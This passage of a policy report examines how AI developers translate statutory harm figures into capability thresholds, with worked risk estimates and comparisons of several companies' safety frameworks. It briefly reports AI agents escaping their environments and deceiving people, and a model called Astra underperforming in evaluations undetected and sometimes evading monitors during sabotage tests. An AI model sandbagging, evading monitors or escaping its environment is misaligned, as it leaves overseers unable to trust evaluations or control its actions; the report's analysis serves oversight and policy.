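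*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, meets or exceeds many of the AI Act's criteria associated with systemic risk. ESM3 may still fall outside the rules, because they cover only general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines generally expect to generate language. The paper argues that this dependence on human language "seems to hamstring" the systemic-risk mechanism. A better measure of harm would therefore not, by itself, bring every dangerous biological model under the Act.

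A fixed figure would also have drawbacks. A threshold of fifty casualties is easy to check but doesn't cover a stolen election. A law that set equivalent figures for deaths, lost privacy and damaged institutions would need to decide how much of one equals how much of another, and any answer would be controversial. The EU's drafters left that choice to providers and the AI Office to make case by case.

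### Providers that haven't signed

The EU Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It could use a single threshold, or a method without tiers, as long as it can show that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

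Non-signatories may still find the EU Code hard to ignore. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with those in the Code, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may also influence expectations outside Europe. A non-signatory that refused to set tiers for manipulation could say it had never promised to, but it would still have to explain how it assesses that risk.

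Signing a code of practice doesn't guarantee compliance either. The European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a provider complies. A harmonised European standard, once there is one, would create that presumption under Article 55.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, which could have extended the EU Code to companies such as Meta. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, which helps signatories but doesn't bind anyone else. The Omnibus did not change the definitions of "risk", "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk".

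### Penalties and enforcement in 2026

When the enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum for providers with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

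Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, withholds information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. In setting the amount, it considers commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. Article 93 may matter more for thresholds, because it lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no official a comparable power.

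Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, so officials can't yet hold every model in use to the same standard.

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on EU rules, thinks the requests give some indication of what the office expects, and notes that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

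The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A justification for one model can involve virology, cybersecurity and the psychology of persuasion, and each signatory may release several models a year. The Omnibus requires the Union to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process.

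*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, pointed to cases that summer of AI agents escaping their environments and deceiving people, and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider under these provisions or published a decision on whether any provider's tiers are appropriate. Providers would probably learn more about what "acceptable" means from the first such decision than from the EU Code. Until then, they have to guess how much risk the AI Office will tolerate when they set their tiers, and the office has no precedent for judging their justifications.

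## Turning a size of harm into a capability threshold

A provider in Europe has to guess how severe and how likely a harm must be before the AI Office will object. In California and New York, state law defines how severe the harm must be, but a developer still has to decide how likely it must be to count as a "material" risk before it can work out how capable a model may be.

### The steps from harm to test

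*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) described the basic approach before either state law existed. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. It then traces how a model could lead to that harm, works out how capable the model must be before the risk exceeds the limit, and sets the capability threshold at that level.

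In more detail, the developer has to:

1. choose a scenario, including who attacks and with what resources;
2. list the steps that the attacker, or a model acting alone, must complete;
3. estimate how many people would try, and how much the model raises their chance of completing every step;
4. estimate how large the harm from a success would be, and what share of successes would exceed the severity line;
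5. multiply these figures and compare the result with the probability it is willing to accept;
6. find test results that stand for the level of ability at which the two are equal.

The state acts fix the severity line and limit which scenarios count, but they don't supply any of the probabilities.

Estimating how much the model raises the chance of success also requires a baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' AI systems. The state exclusion for public information suggests that it should not, since it compares a model's output only with sources other than foundation models. A developer that gave its control group a rival's chatbot would measure less uplift than one that provided a search engine, and would have trouble reconciling its result with the exclusion.

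### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer worries that its model could help people with a little chemistry training make and release a toxic agent. It estimates that 100 people a year would try, and that the model would raise their success rate from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. The model would therefore add 0.4 successful attacks a year.

The developer thinks 20 percent of those attacks would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which gives 0.08 such attacks a year, or one every 12.5 years.

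It then makes the same kind of estimate for attacks that harm more than 1,000 people. If the chance that an attack exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size, an attack is one-twentieth as likely to harm more than 1,000 people as to harm more than 50. That gives 0.004 attacks a year, or one every 250 years.

Suppose the developer will accept up to 0.05 attacks a year. At the statutory line of 50 people, the model is over that limit and needs safeguards. If the developer set its own line at 1,000 people, the same model would be well under the limit. With a stricter limit of 0.001 attacks a year, the model would need safeguards at either line.

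A developer that wants to avoid adding safeguards can therefore raise either the amount of harm it counts as catastrophic or the probability of that harm it accepts. The statute limits the first with a number but the second only with the word "material".

### Working backwards to a test result

The developer can work backwards from the same calculation, used so far to assess one model, to set a capability threshold for future models. Suppose its cut-off is 0.05 added attacks a year that cause the statutory level of harm, and 20 percent of successful attacks reach that level. It can then accept 0.25 added successes a year (0.05 divided by 0.20). With 100 attempts a year, the success rate could rise from 0.1 percent to 0.35 percent.

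Measuring such a small difference directly would require a trial with thousands of participants, but the developer can measure the individual steps instead. Suppose the attack has five equally difficult steps and fails if any one of them fails. Someone who completes each step 25 percent of the time will complete all five about 0.1 percent of the time. If the model raises the success rate for each step to 35 percent, the chance of completing all five rises to about 0.5 percent, roughly five times as high.

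The table gives the success rate per step at which the model would reach the threshold. Without the model, the rate is 25.1 percent.

| Attacks a year the developer accepts | Line at 50 people | Line at 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32% | 55% |
| 0.001 | 25.4% | 29% |

Changing either the severity line or the accepted frequency moves the threshold a great deal. With the statutory line and the strict cut-off, the threshold is so close to the baseline that no realistic trial could tell them apart. A developer using both would in practice have to treat any measurable help as too much.

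Even the larger differences are hard to detect. A trial would need roughly 330 people with the model and 330 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 35 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. The largest laboratory trial among the earlier studies of this kind listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) had 153 novices. It found no significant uplift on its main measure and a modest benefit at intermediate stages, but a trial of that size could easily miss an effect big enough to matter here.

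Trials with people are also slow, so developers often use automated benchmarks instead. Somebody then has to judge what a benchmark score means for a real attack. In the procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), an estimator imagines a model that can reliably solve a given task but nothing harder. The estimator then gives the minimum, most plausible and maximum success rates for attackers who have that model, allowing for the time they would lose to its errors. This is the least reliable step in the derivation, because the estimator usually has no record of real attacks to check the answer against.

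### How quickly large attacks become rarer

The worked example assumed that attacks above 1,000 people are twenty times rarer than attacks above 50. More generally, the chance that an attack harms more than *h* people may be proportional to *h*^(−*k*), where a larger *k* means that big attacks are rarer. Moving the line from 50 to 1,000 then divides the frequency by 20^*k*:

| *k* | Frequency divided by | Attacks above 1,000 people a year in the example |
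|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.004 |
| 1.4 | 66 | 0.0012 |

Terrorist attacks follow this pattern fairly well. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, fitted it to 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured someone. Their results correspond to a *k* of about 1.4 for deaths and 1.5 for deaths and injuries together. The exponents they report are higher by one because they describe the chance of an attack of a particular size, not the chance of exceeding that size. The fit for deaths and injuries together begins at 47 casualties, close to the statutory line.

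For attacks in the industrialised countries of the OECD, *k* was about 1. For chemical and biological attacks it was 0.5, which would make very large attacks much less rare. These weapons matter most under the state definition, but the evidence on them is the weakest. The estimate rests on 19 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues warn that the casualty figure for the largest, the Tokyo sarin attack, is too high.

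The database behind these figures counts deaths and all injuries, while the statutes count only deaths and serious injuries. It lists about 5,000 casualties for the Tokyo attack, although only 54 patients were in critical or severe condition. Excluding less serious injuries would greatly reduce the casualty count for the largest chemical attack and would probably raise *k*.

The difference also matters when a developer sets its own harm threshold in deaths. In Clauset and colleagues' data, attacks injured a little over two people for each one they killed. If half of those injuries were serious, an attack with 1,000 deaths would kill or seriously injure about 2,000 people, forty times the statutory figure. With a *k* of 1.4, such attacks would be about 175 times rarer than attacks at the statutory figure, rather than 66 times.

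Extrapolating to still larger attacks is less reliable. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put the chance of at least one attack the size of 11 September 2001 between 1968 and 2007 at 11 to 35 percent. That range is wide even though the period had already ended and the data included more than 13,000 deadly attacks. They also found that two other mathematical curves fitted the data about as well. A contagious pathogen might follow none of these curves, because the number of victims would depend on how the pathogen spread as well as on what the attacker did.

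### Choosing a probability for "material"

The cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.001 in the example are arbitrary, and there is no agreed alternative in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' limits on the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. British regulators treated a chance of one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators set the limit at one in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations.

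The model in the example would fail both tests, since 0.004 attacks a year is forty times the British limit. But a company could fairly object that those regulators had decades of accident data and were weighing different benefits. None of the state acts adopts the regulators' figures.

A developer also doesn't have to use the same cut-off for every size of harm. If courts read "material" as they do in securities law, where probability is weighed against magnitude, the acceptable frequency should fall as the harm grows. Suppose the developer accepts 0.05 attacks a year above 50 people and, because the harm is twenty times larger, only 0.0025 above 1,000. The model's estimated 0.004 now exceeds the limit at 1,000 people too, so the developer gains nothing by moving the severity line. (It would still gain something if *k* were 1.4, because the estimate would fall to 0.0012.)

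The acts don't specify the period over which to measure the probability either. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but note that making a biological weapon can take several years. A developer that looked only one year ahead could leave out most of the risk from such weapons.

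How a developer divides up its risks can matter as much as the cut-off. If it splits chemical attacks into ten scenarios, each with 0.01 expected attacks a year, every scenario falls below a cut-off of 0.05, but the total is 0.1, twice the cut-off. American rocket-launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, so that the total stayed roughly the same. A framework that applies its cut-off to each scenario should also state the total across scenarios.

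Some experts think the overall risk is far above any of these cut-offs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they put the probability of such harm over five years at 10 percent or more (about 2 percent a year) if current trends continue. A risk of that size would be hard to call immaterial. But a developer needs an estimate for its own models, and these estimates cover AI as a whole and include harms that the state definition leaves out, such as inequality.

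Few companies have publicly stated what probability they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they define that probability, and none scored 25 percent or higher.

### How well researchers can make these estimates

#### Cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which builds nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing to sabotage of infrastructure. Each estimates the economic damage per year, with and without AI, from the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing every step and the damage from a successful attack.

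Nine security experts considered an attack that holds a small company's data to ransom, and estimated how these figures would change as AI systems solved harder benchmark tasks. Each expert made about 50 estimates. They discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, and a computer simulation combined their answers.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is a problem for anyone using the state definition, because whether a harm exceeds a billion dollars depends on the damage per attack.

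Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play the part of several experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human and simulated estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

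*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to connect such estimates to a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 completed all the steps. Two models released in April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. The paper proposes that completing all the steps even once should trigger stronger safeguards.

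This threshold is easy to check, but the result depends heavily on how the developer runs the test. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts would still fail all ten in about 60 percent of tests. Models also do better with more computation per attempt. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance.

They also estimated the damage, using their own illustrative figures. A developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies public access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year.

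Such a model does not necessarily pose a catastrophic risk under the state acts. As Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, their figure is an annual total, while the statutory billion dollars must come from a single incident. The developer needs to know how often a single attack would cause more than a billion dollars in harm, which can't be determined from an expected annual total.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) has the same limitation for biological weapons. It multiplies the success probabilities of the steps in a model's instructions and weights the result by the casualties expected from historical data. An expected toll of five people per attempt could mean five victims every time or 5,000 once in a thousand attempts, and only the second case could meet the state definition.

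#### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold for biological attacks. Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, instead measured the quality of attack plans. They collected plans from 527 teams of non-experts, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and the nuclear one involved smuggling material for a weapon. Nobody carried out the plans, but specialists graded them without knowing which teams had used the model.

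Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10 percent of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only uplift for radiological weapons met this test. After Amazon added safeguards and retested it, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

A minimum of 10 percent of the scale is hard to meet for rare events, because on a probability scale it means ten percentage points. The model in the worked example raises the chance of a successful attack by only 0.4 points, so a test of the whole attack would miss it. A test of each step would detect it, but only barely. That test would miss a model that raised the chance of success at each step by seven points, even though that increase is enough to reach the example's threshold of 32 percent.

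The grades also show how hard it is for experts to judge severity. Technical experts gave the chemical plans made with the model, on average, an 11 percent chance of releasing the agent as intended and an 11 percent chance of causing mass casualties. Those averages imply that almost every successful release would harm at least 100 people. In the historical records that Gupta and colleagues used, only 11 of the 214 chemical plots that led to the use of an agent caused that many casualties, or about one in twenty.

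For biological plans, the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent, while experts in terrorist operations put it at nearly 20 percent. None of the 89 biological plots in the records caused 100 casualties, so the historical data can't resolve the disagreement.

#### Capabilities without a direct victim

Some capability thresholds can't come from this kind of calculation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists automated AI research among the dangers that companies' frameworks most often cover. A model that speeds up AI research doesn't kill anyone directly, but it could lead to models that do. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their threshold for this ability on whether AI progress has sped up beyond its usual trend, rather than on an estimate of harm.

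### Whether such uncertain estimates can bind anyone

One objection is that numbers this uncertain shouldn't determine what a company may release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that researchers rely on uplift studies for these weapons because they lack reliable risk estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as being at an early stage and finds that the proper use of expert estimates has not been studied enough.

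The worked example has the same weakness. If 10 people a year would try to make the toxic agent, the model adds 0.008 attacks a year that harm more than 50 people. If 1,000 would try, it adds 0.8. The developer could defend either assumption, but the results fall on opposite sides of its cut-off.

Koessler and colleagues accept most of this objection. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to inform, but not determine, where they set capability thresholds. Companies should then rely mainly on the thresholds, they argue, because abilities can be tested more reliably than risk can be estimated. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find where they disagree. For example, a critic who thinks 1,000 people would try can dispute the published number, but would have little to challenge if the framework only called the risk low.

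A developer that refuses to estimate the risk is still making a judgement, because any capability threshold implies that it accepts the risk from models just below it. In the example, a developer with a line at 1,000 people and a cut-off of 0.05 would set its threshold at 55 percent per step. A model just below that level would add five successful attacks a year, one of which would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, there would be one such attack every decade, and it would be hard to argue that this risk isn't material.

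Rough estimates are therefore more useful for ruling out very high thresholds than for choosing between similar ones. A court would have little reason to fault a developer for choosing a threshold of 35 percent instead of 32, but it might well question a choice of 55 percent.

Bias may be the more serious problem, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose low estimates, and the uncertainty makes them easy to defend. For instance, it could replace human experts with a language model, which would be cheaper and, judging by the ransomware results, probably give a lower figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different assessors about each step of an attack so that none of them can easily skew the total.

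## What developers' published frameworks do with the legal definitions

Large developers' published frameworks state a size of harm, or use only an adjective such as "severe", and then describe the abilities that would worry the company. They don't show a calculation like the one in the worked example. OpenAI has published two documents with very different harm figures, so comparing them is the clearest test of whether the figure affects which abilities a developer describes.

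### OpenAI's two harm figures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, concerns "severe harm", which a footnote defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, these thresholds are about forty times the state's threshold for casualties and two hundred times its threshold for damage. OpenAI says in the footnote that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

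Developers commonly used figures of this size before any law set one. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. It counted only harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise, a much stricter test than the statutes' "materially contribute".

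In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. It is OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework OpenAI must keep under the EU Code. Its harm figure is "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" of property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

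OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after finding that a model called Astra might have dangerous hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the policy dates to 2023. The April 2025 text still appears to be the latest published version.

### The thresholds side by side

The table compares the biological, chemical and cyber thresholds in the two documents.

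| Ability | Preparedness Framework: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Frontier Governance Framework: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, lower threshold | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Tier 2: the same |
| Biological and chemical, upper threshold | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Tier 3: the same |
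| Cyber, lower threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Tier 2: the same, but described as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| Cyber, upper threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Tier 3: the same |
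| Anything less | No threshold | Tier 1: help that is mostly minor or no better than public sources |

The capability descriptions barely changed with the lower harm figure. OpenAI copied the biological and chemical thresholds and the upper cyber threshold nearly word for word. The one real change, the reference to small organisations, could even make the lower cyber threshold harder to reach, since a model that helped only a large intelligence service might not count. The new Tier 1 describes models that OpenAI considers less dangerous, so it doesn't add a stricter test.

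That is surprising if harm figures determine thresholds. With the invented numbers in the worked example, moving the severity line from 2,000 people to 50 would lower the threshold from a 63 percent success rate per step to 32 percent. The same model could be well below the first threshold and well above the second.

#### Why the wording might stay the same

The most charitable explanation is that the old thresholds were already low enough. OpenAI links its lower biological and chemical threshold to terrorist attacks with known agents, and such an attack could easily kill sixty people rather than six thousand. A beginner who can make a nerve agent is dangerous at either scale. On this view, OpenAI set the threshold by first picking a worrying ability, and the figure in the footnote had little effect on it.

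In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses severity mainly to decide which subjects to track. A subject qualifies if there is a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, if the outcome wasn't achievable with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI then sets the subject's thresholds at abilities that "meaningfully" increase the risk, but gives no formula for deciding which increases are meaningful.

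A lower harm figure should then lead a developer to cover more subjects rather than lower its thresholds, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does cover more. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons, which were previously listed as topics for further research. But California's statute or the EU Code names each of these subjects, so OpenAI would have had to add them whatever harm figure it used.

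The thresholds may also have changed while the wording stayed the same. For example, "meaningful" help could correspond to one test score in 2025 and a lower one in 2026. OpenAI says it decides in advance which levels of performance suggest that a model has reached a tier, but its framework doesn't publish those levels, so an outsider can't tell whether they have changed.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI added the legal figure to a document whose thresholds it had already chosen. SB 53 doesn't forbid this, since a threshold chosen for one purpose can still serve another. But OpenAI would then need to explain why a threshold designed around thousands of victims also identifies the models that could contribute to the deaths of sixty people, and the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't include that explanation.

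#### The models that could fall between the two figures

Such models are most likely to be found in Tier 1. For weapons, this tier includes a model that gives minor uplift or "lowers barriers to experts". OpenAI's examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures.

The trained chemist who cannot keep a nerve agent stable is an expert in this sense. A model that solved the problem might stay in Tier 1, because it wouldn't have helped a beginner and the agent wouldn't be new. If the chemist then killed sixty people, the harm would exceed the state severity line, and the model would arguably have contributed materially to it. A threshold written for the fifty-person figure would probably need a tier that covers this case, such as one for models that help trained people past a step where they commonly fail.

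The Frontier Governance Framework promises safeguards tailored to a model's capability, even in Tier 1, so OpenAI might well restrict the chemist's request. But the tiers alone don't show that the company considers the case important.

### Where OpenAI's compliance document departs from the law

#### Injuries

OpenAI's harm figure counts only deaths, while the statutes also count serious injuries. The Tokyo sarin attack, for example, killed 14 people, well short of OpenAI's figure, but its 54 critical or severe cases are enough to exceed the statutory threshold.

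OpenAI could reasonably reply that the sentence covers risks of severe harm "including" those above fifty fatalities, so the figure is an example and not a limit. It could also point out that elsewhere in the document it promises to manage catastrophic risks "as defined under" California's act, which also counts injuries. A court would probably accept that the document as a whole refers to the right definition. But the people who design the tests may still work from the shorter version, and would then underrate risks such as a chemical weapon that mostly injures its victims.

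#### Radiological weapons

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Tiers 2 and 3 mention only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI explains that nuclear weapons need fissile material and classified knowledge, so nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

The explanation is much weaker for a radiological weapon, which can be as simple as an explosive packed with stolen radioactive material from medical or industrial equipment. Both states list radiological weapons separately from nuclear ones. In their trial of an Amazon model, Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for these weapons, but until it adds a tier, its published framework doesn't specify the level at which a model's help with one becomes a concern.

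#### Manipulation

OpenAI's framework includes a heading for harmful manipulation among its risk tiers but defines no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release addresses the risk better than testing a model beforehand. That may be sensible for an influence campaign, which might be visible only as a pattern across thousands of accounts.

The gap has no effect in California, but the EU Code requires measurable tiers for this risk. OpenAI can point out that the public document is only a summary, and the version it sends to the AI Office may contain more. If it doesn't, OpenAI's argument for monitoring supports changing the Code but does not clearly show that OpenAI complies with it.

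#### A top tier that a model has already reached

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as OpenAI's first to reach that level.

The Critical threshold and Tier 3 have the same wording. If that wording means the same thing in both documents, Astra is also at Tier 3, the top cyber tier of the Frontier Governance Framework. The EU Code requires at least one tier that the provider's models haven't reached, so OpenAI would then need a new one, unless the unpublished version already contains it.

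Astra is also a hard case for the loss-of-control tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory. Tier 2 describes a model whose work matches a human expert's and which can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. When testers told it to, Astra could underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it could sometimes evade monitors while carrying out sabotage. Whether this meets Tier 2 depends on how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so "reliably", and the framework doesn't specify a rate.

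### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary policies earlier than OpenAI did. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and other regulations. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

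Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has a harm figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, which covers the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A footnote leaves the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. Two hundred deaths in a railway station would hardly fit the policy's meaning, though they would be a catastrophic risk under California law if the other elements were met.

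Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic writes the size of the harm into some of its capability thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".
- **New weapons:** a model can significantly help a stronger group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.
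- **Sabotage:** an AI system that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets, could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Changing the harm definition would therefore change some of the thresholds. A model that helps a beginner make enough nerve agent to attack one train carriage might fall below the first threshold if "catastrophic" has its plain meaning, but is probably above it under the statutory meaning. To meet SB 53's requirements, the compliance framework would need to use the statutory meaning or leave the phrase out.

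The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary framework also omit cyberattacks, which are on the statutory list of conduct. Its legal compliance framework covers them, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control. The company's announcement doesn't mention manipulation, for which Anthropic must also set tiers as a signatory of the EU Code.

Anthropic apparently wants lawmakers to keep the lower threshold. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, although its summary of the definition refers only to "significant death, injury, or damage". The proposal would also require developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. It prioritises biological weapons, but not chemical ones, and automated AI research, which isn't on the statutory list.

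Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has continued to change. It had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, which was its fifth text in less than five months if the company numbered its updates in order. Anyone quoting a threshold from it should give the version.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The best-known frameworks of these five companies date from February to September 2025, just before SB 53 became law. They show how companies described harm when no statute set a figure. SB 53 has required large developers to have a compliant framework since January 2026, so the companies may have revised or supplemented these texts.

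The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its misuse thresholds to "additional expected harm at severe scale". To reach the weapons threshold, a model must give that much help to people with low to medium resources. The framework doesn't put a number on "severe", so two assessors with the same test results could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The framework also includes a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This ability is hard to measure, but the threshold shows that a developer can at least describe it.

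Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts with the disasters that the company wants to prevent. It describes how each could happen and has the company assess how far a model would help. The top level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, which is a much narrower standard than a material contribution. Companies with equally capable models could each argue that their own enables nothing unique, but that argument fits poorly with the state exclusion for public information. However, Meta's list of disasters includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, which the single-incident rule probably excludes from the state definition.

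Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025 (unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name), rates models from low to critical risk. Microsoft assesses whether a model gives significant uplift to someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks. The framework sets no casualty or damage figure.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from the same month, has a threshold for models whose expert-level instruction would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy such a weapon. In the worked example, the model raised attackers' success rate to one in two hundred, which is far from reliable, but it still added an attack above the statutory line every 12.5 years. A threshold that requires reliability can therefore exclude a model that helps only a few attackers out of many.

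#### xAI's numbers

xAI came closest to the legal figures. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 focuses on requests that create a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53's draft used the same two numbers that summer, though it also counted serious injuries.

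The company also set thresholds as test scores. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

These scores are easy to check, but neither measures a dangerous ability. The first measures how often the model refuses, so a model that could give exact instructions for making a nerve agent would pass if it refused 96 percent of the time. An attacker could also get an answer by asking repeatedly. If the model answered one request in 20 and each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would give a 64 percent chance of at least one answer.

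The dishonesty score is an even less direct measure of the harm. A model that lied in 49 percent of the tests would pass, and the score doesn't measure whether the model could escape its developer's control or hurt anyone if it did. SB 53 calls for thresholds that identify *capabilities* that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act covers stolen model weights, so it is plainly also concerned with what a model can do once its safeguards are gone, even though xAI could argue that refusals are part of what a model can do in practice.

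#### The figures and wording compared

| Company and document | Harm figure | Wording that links harm to ability |
|---|---|---|
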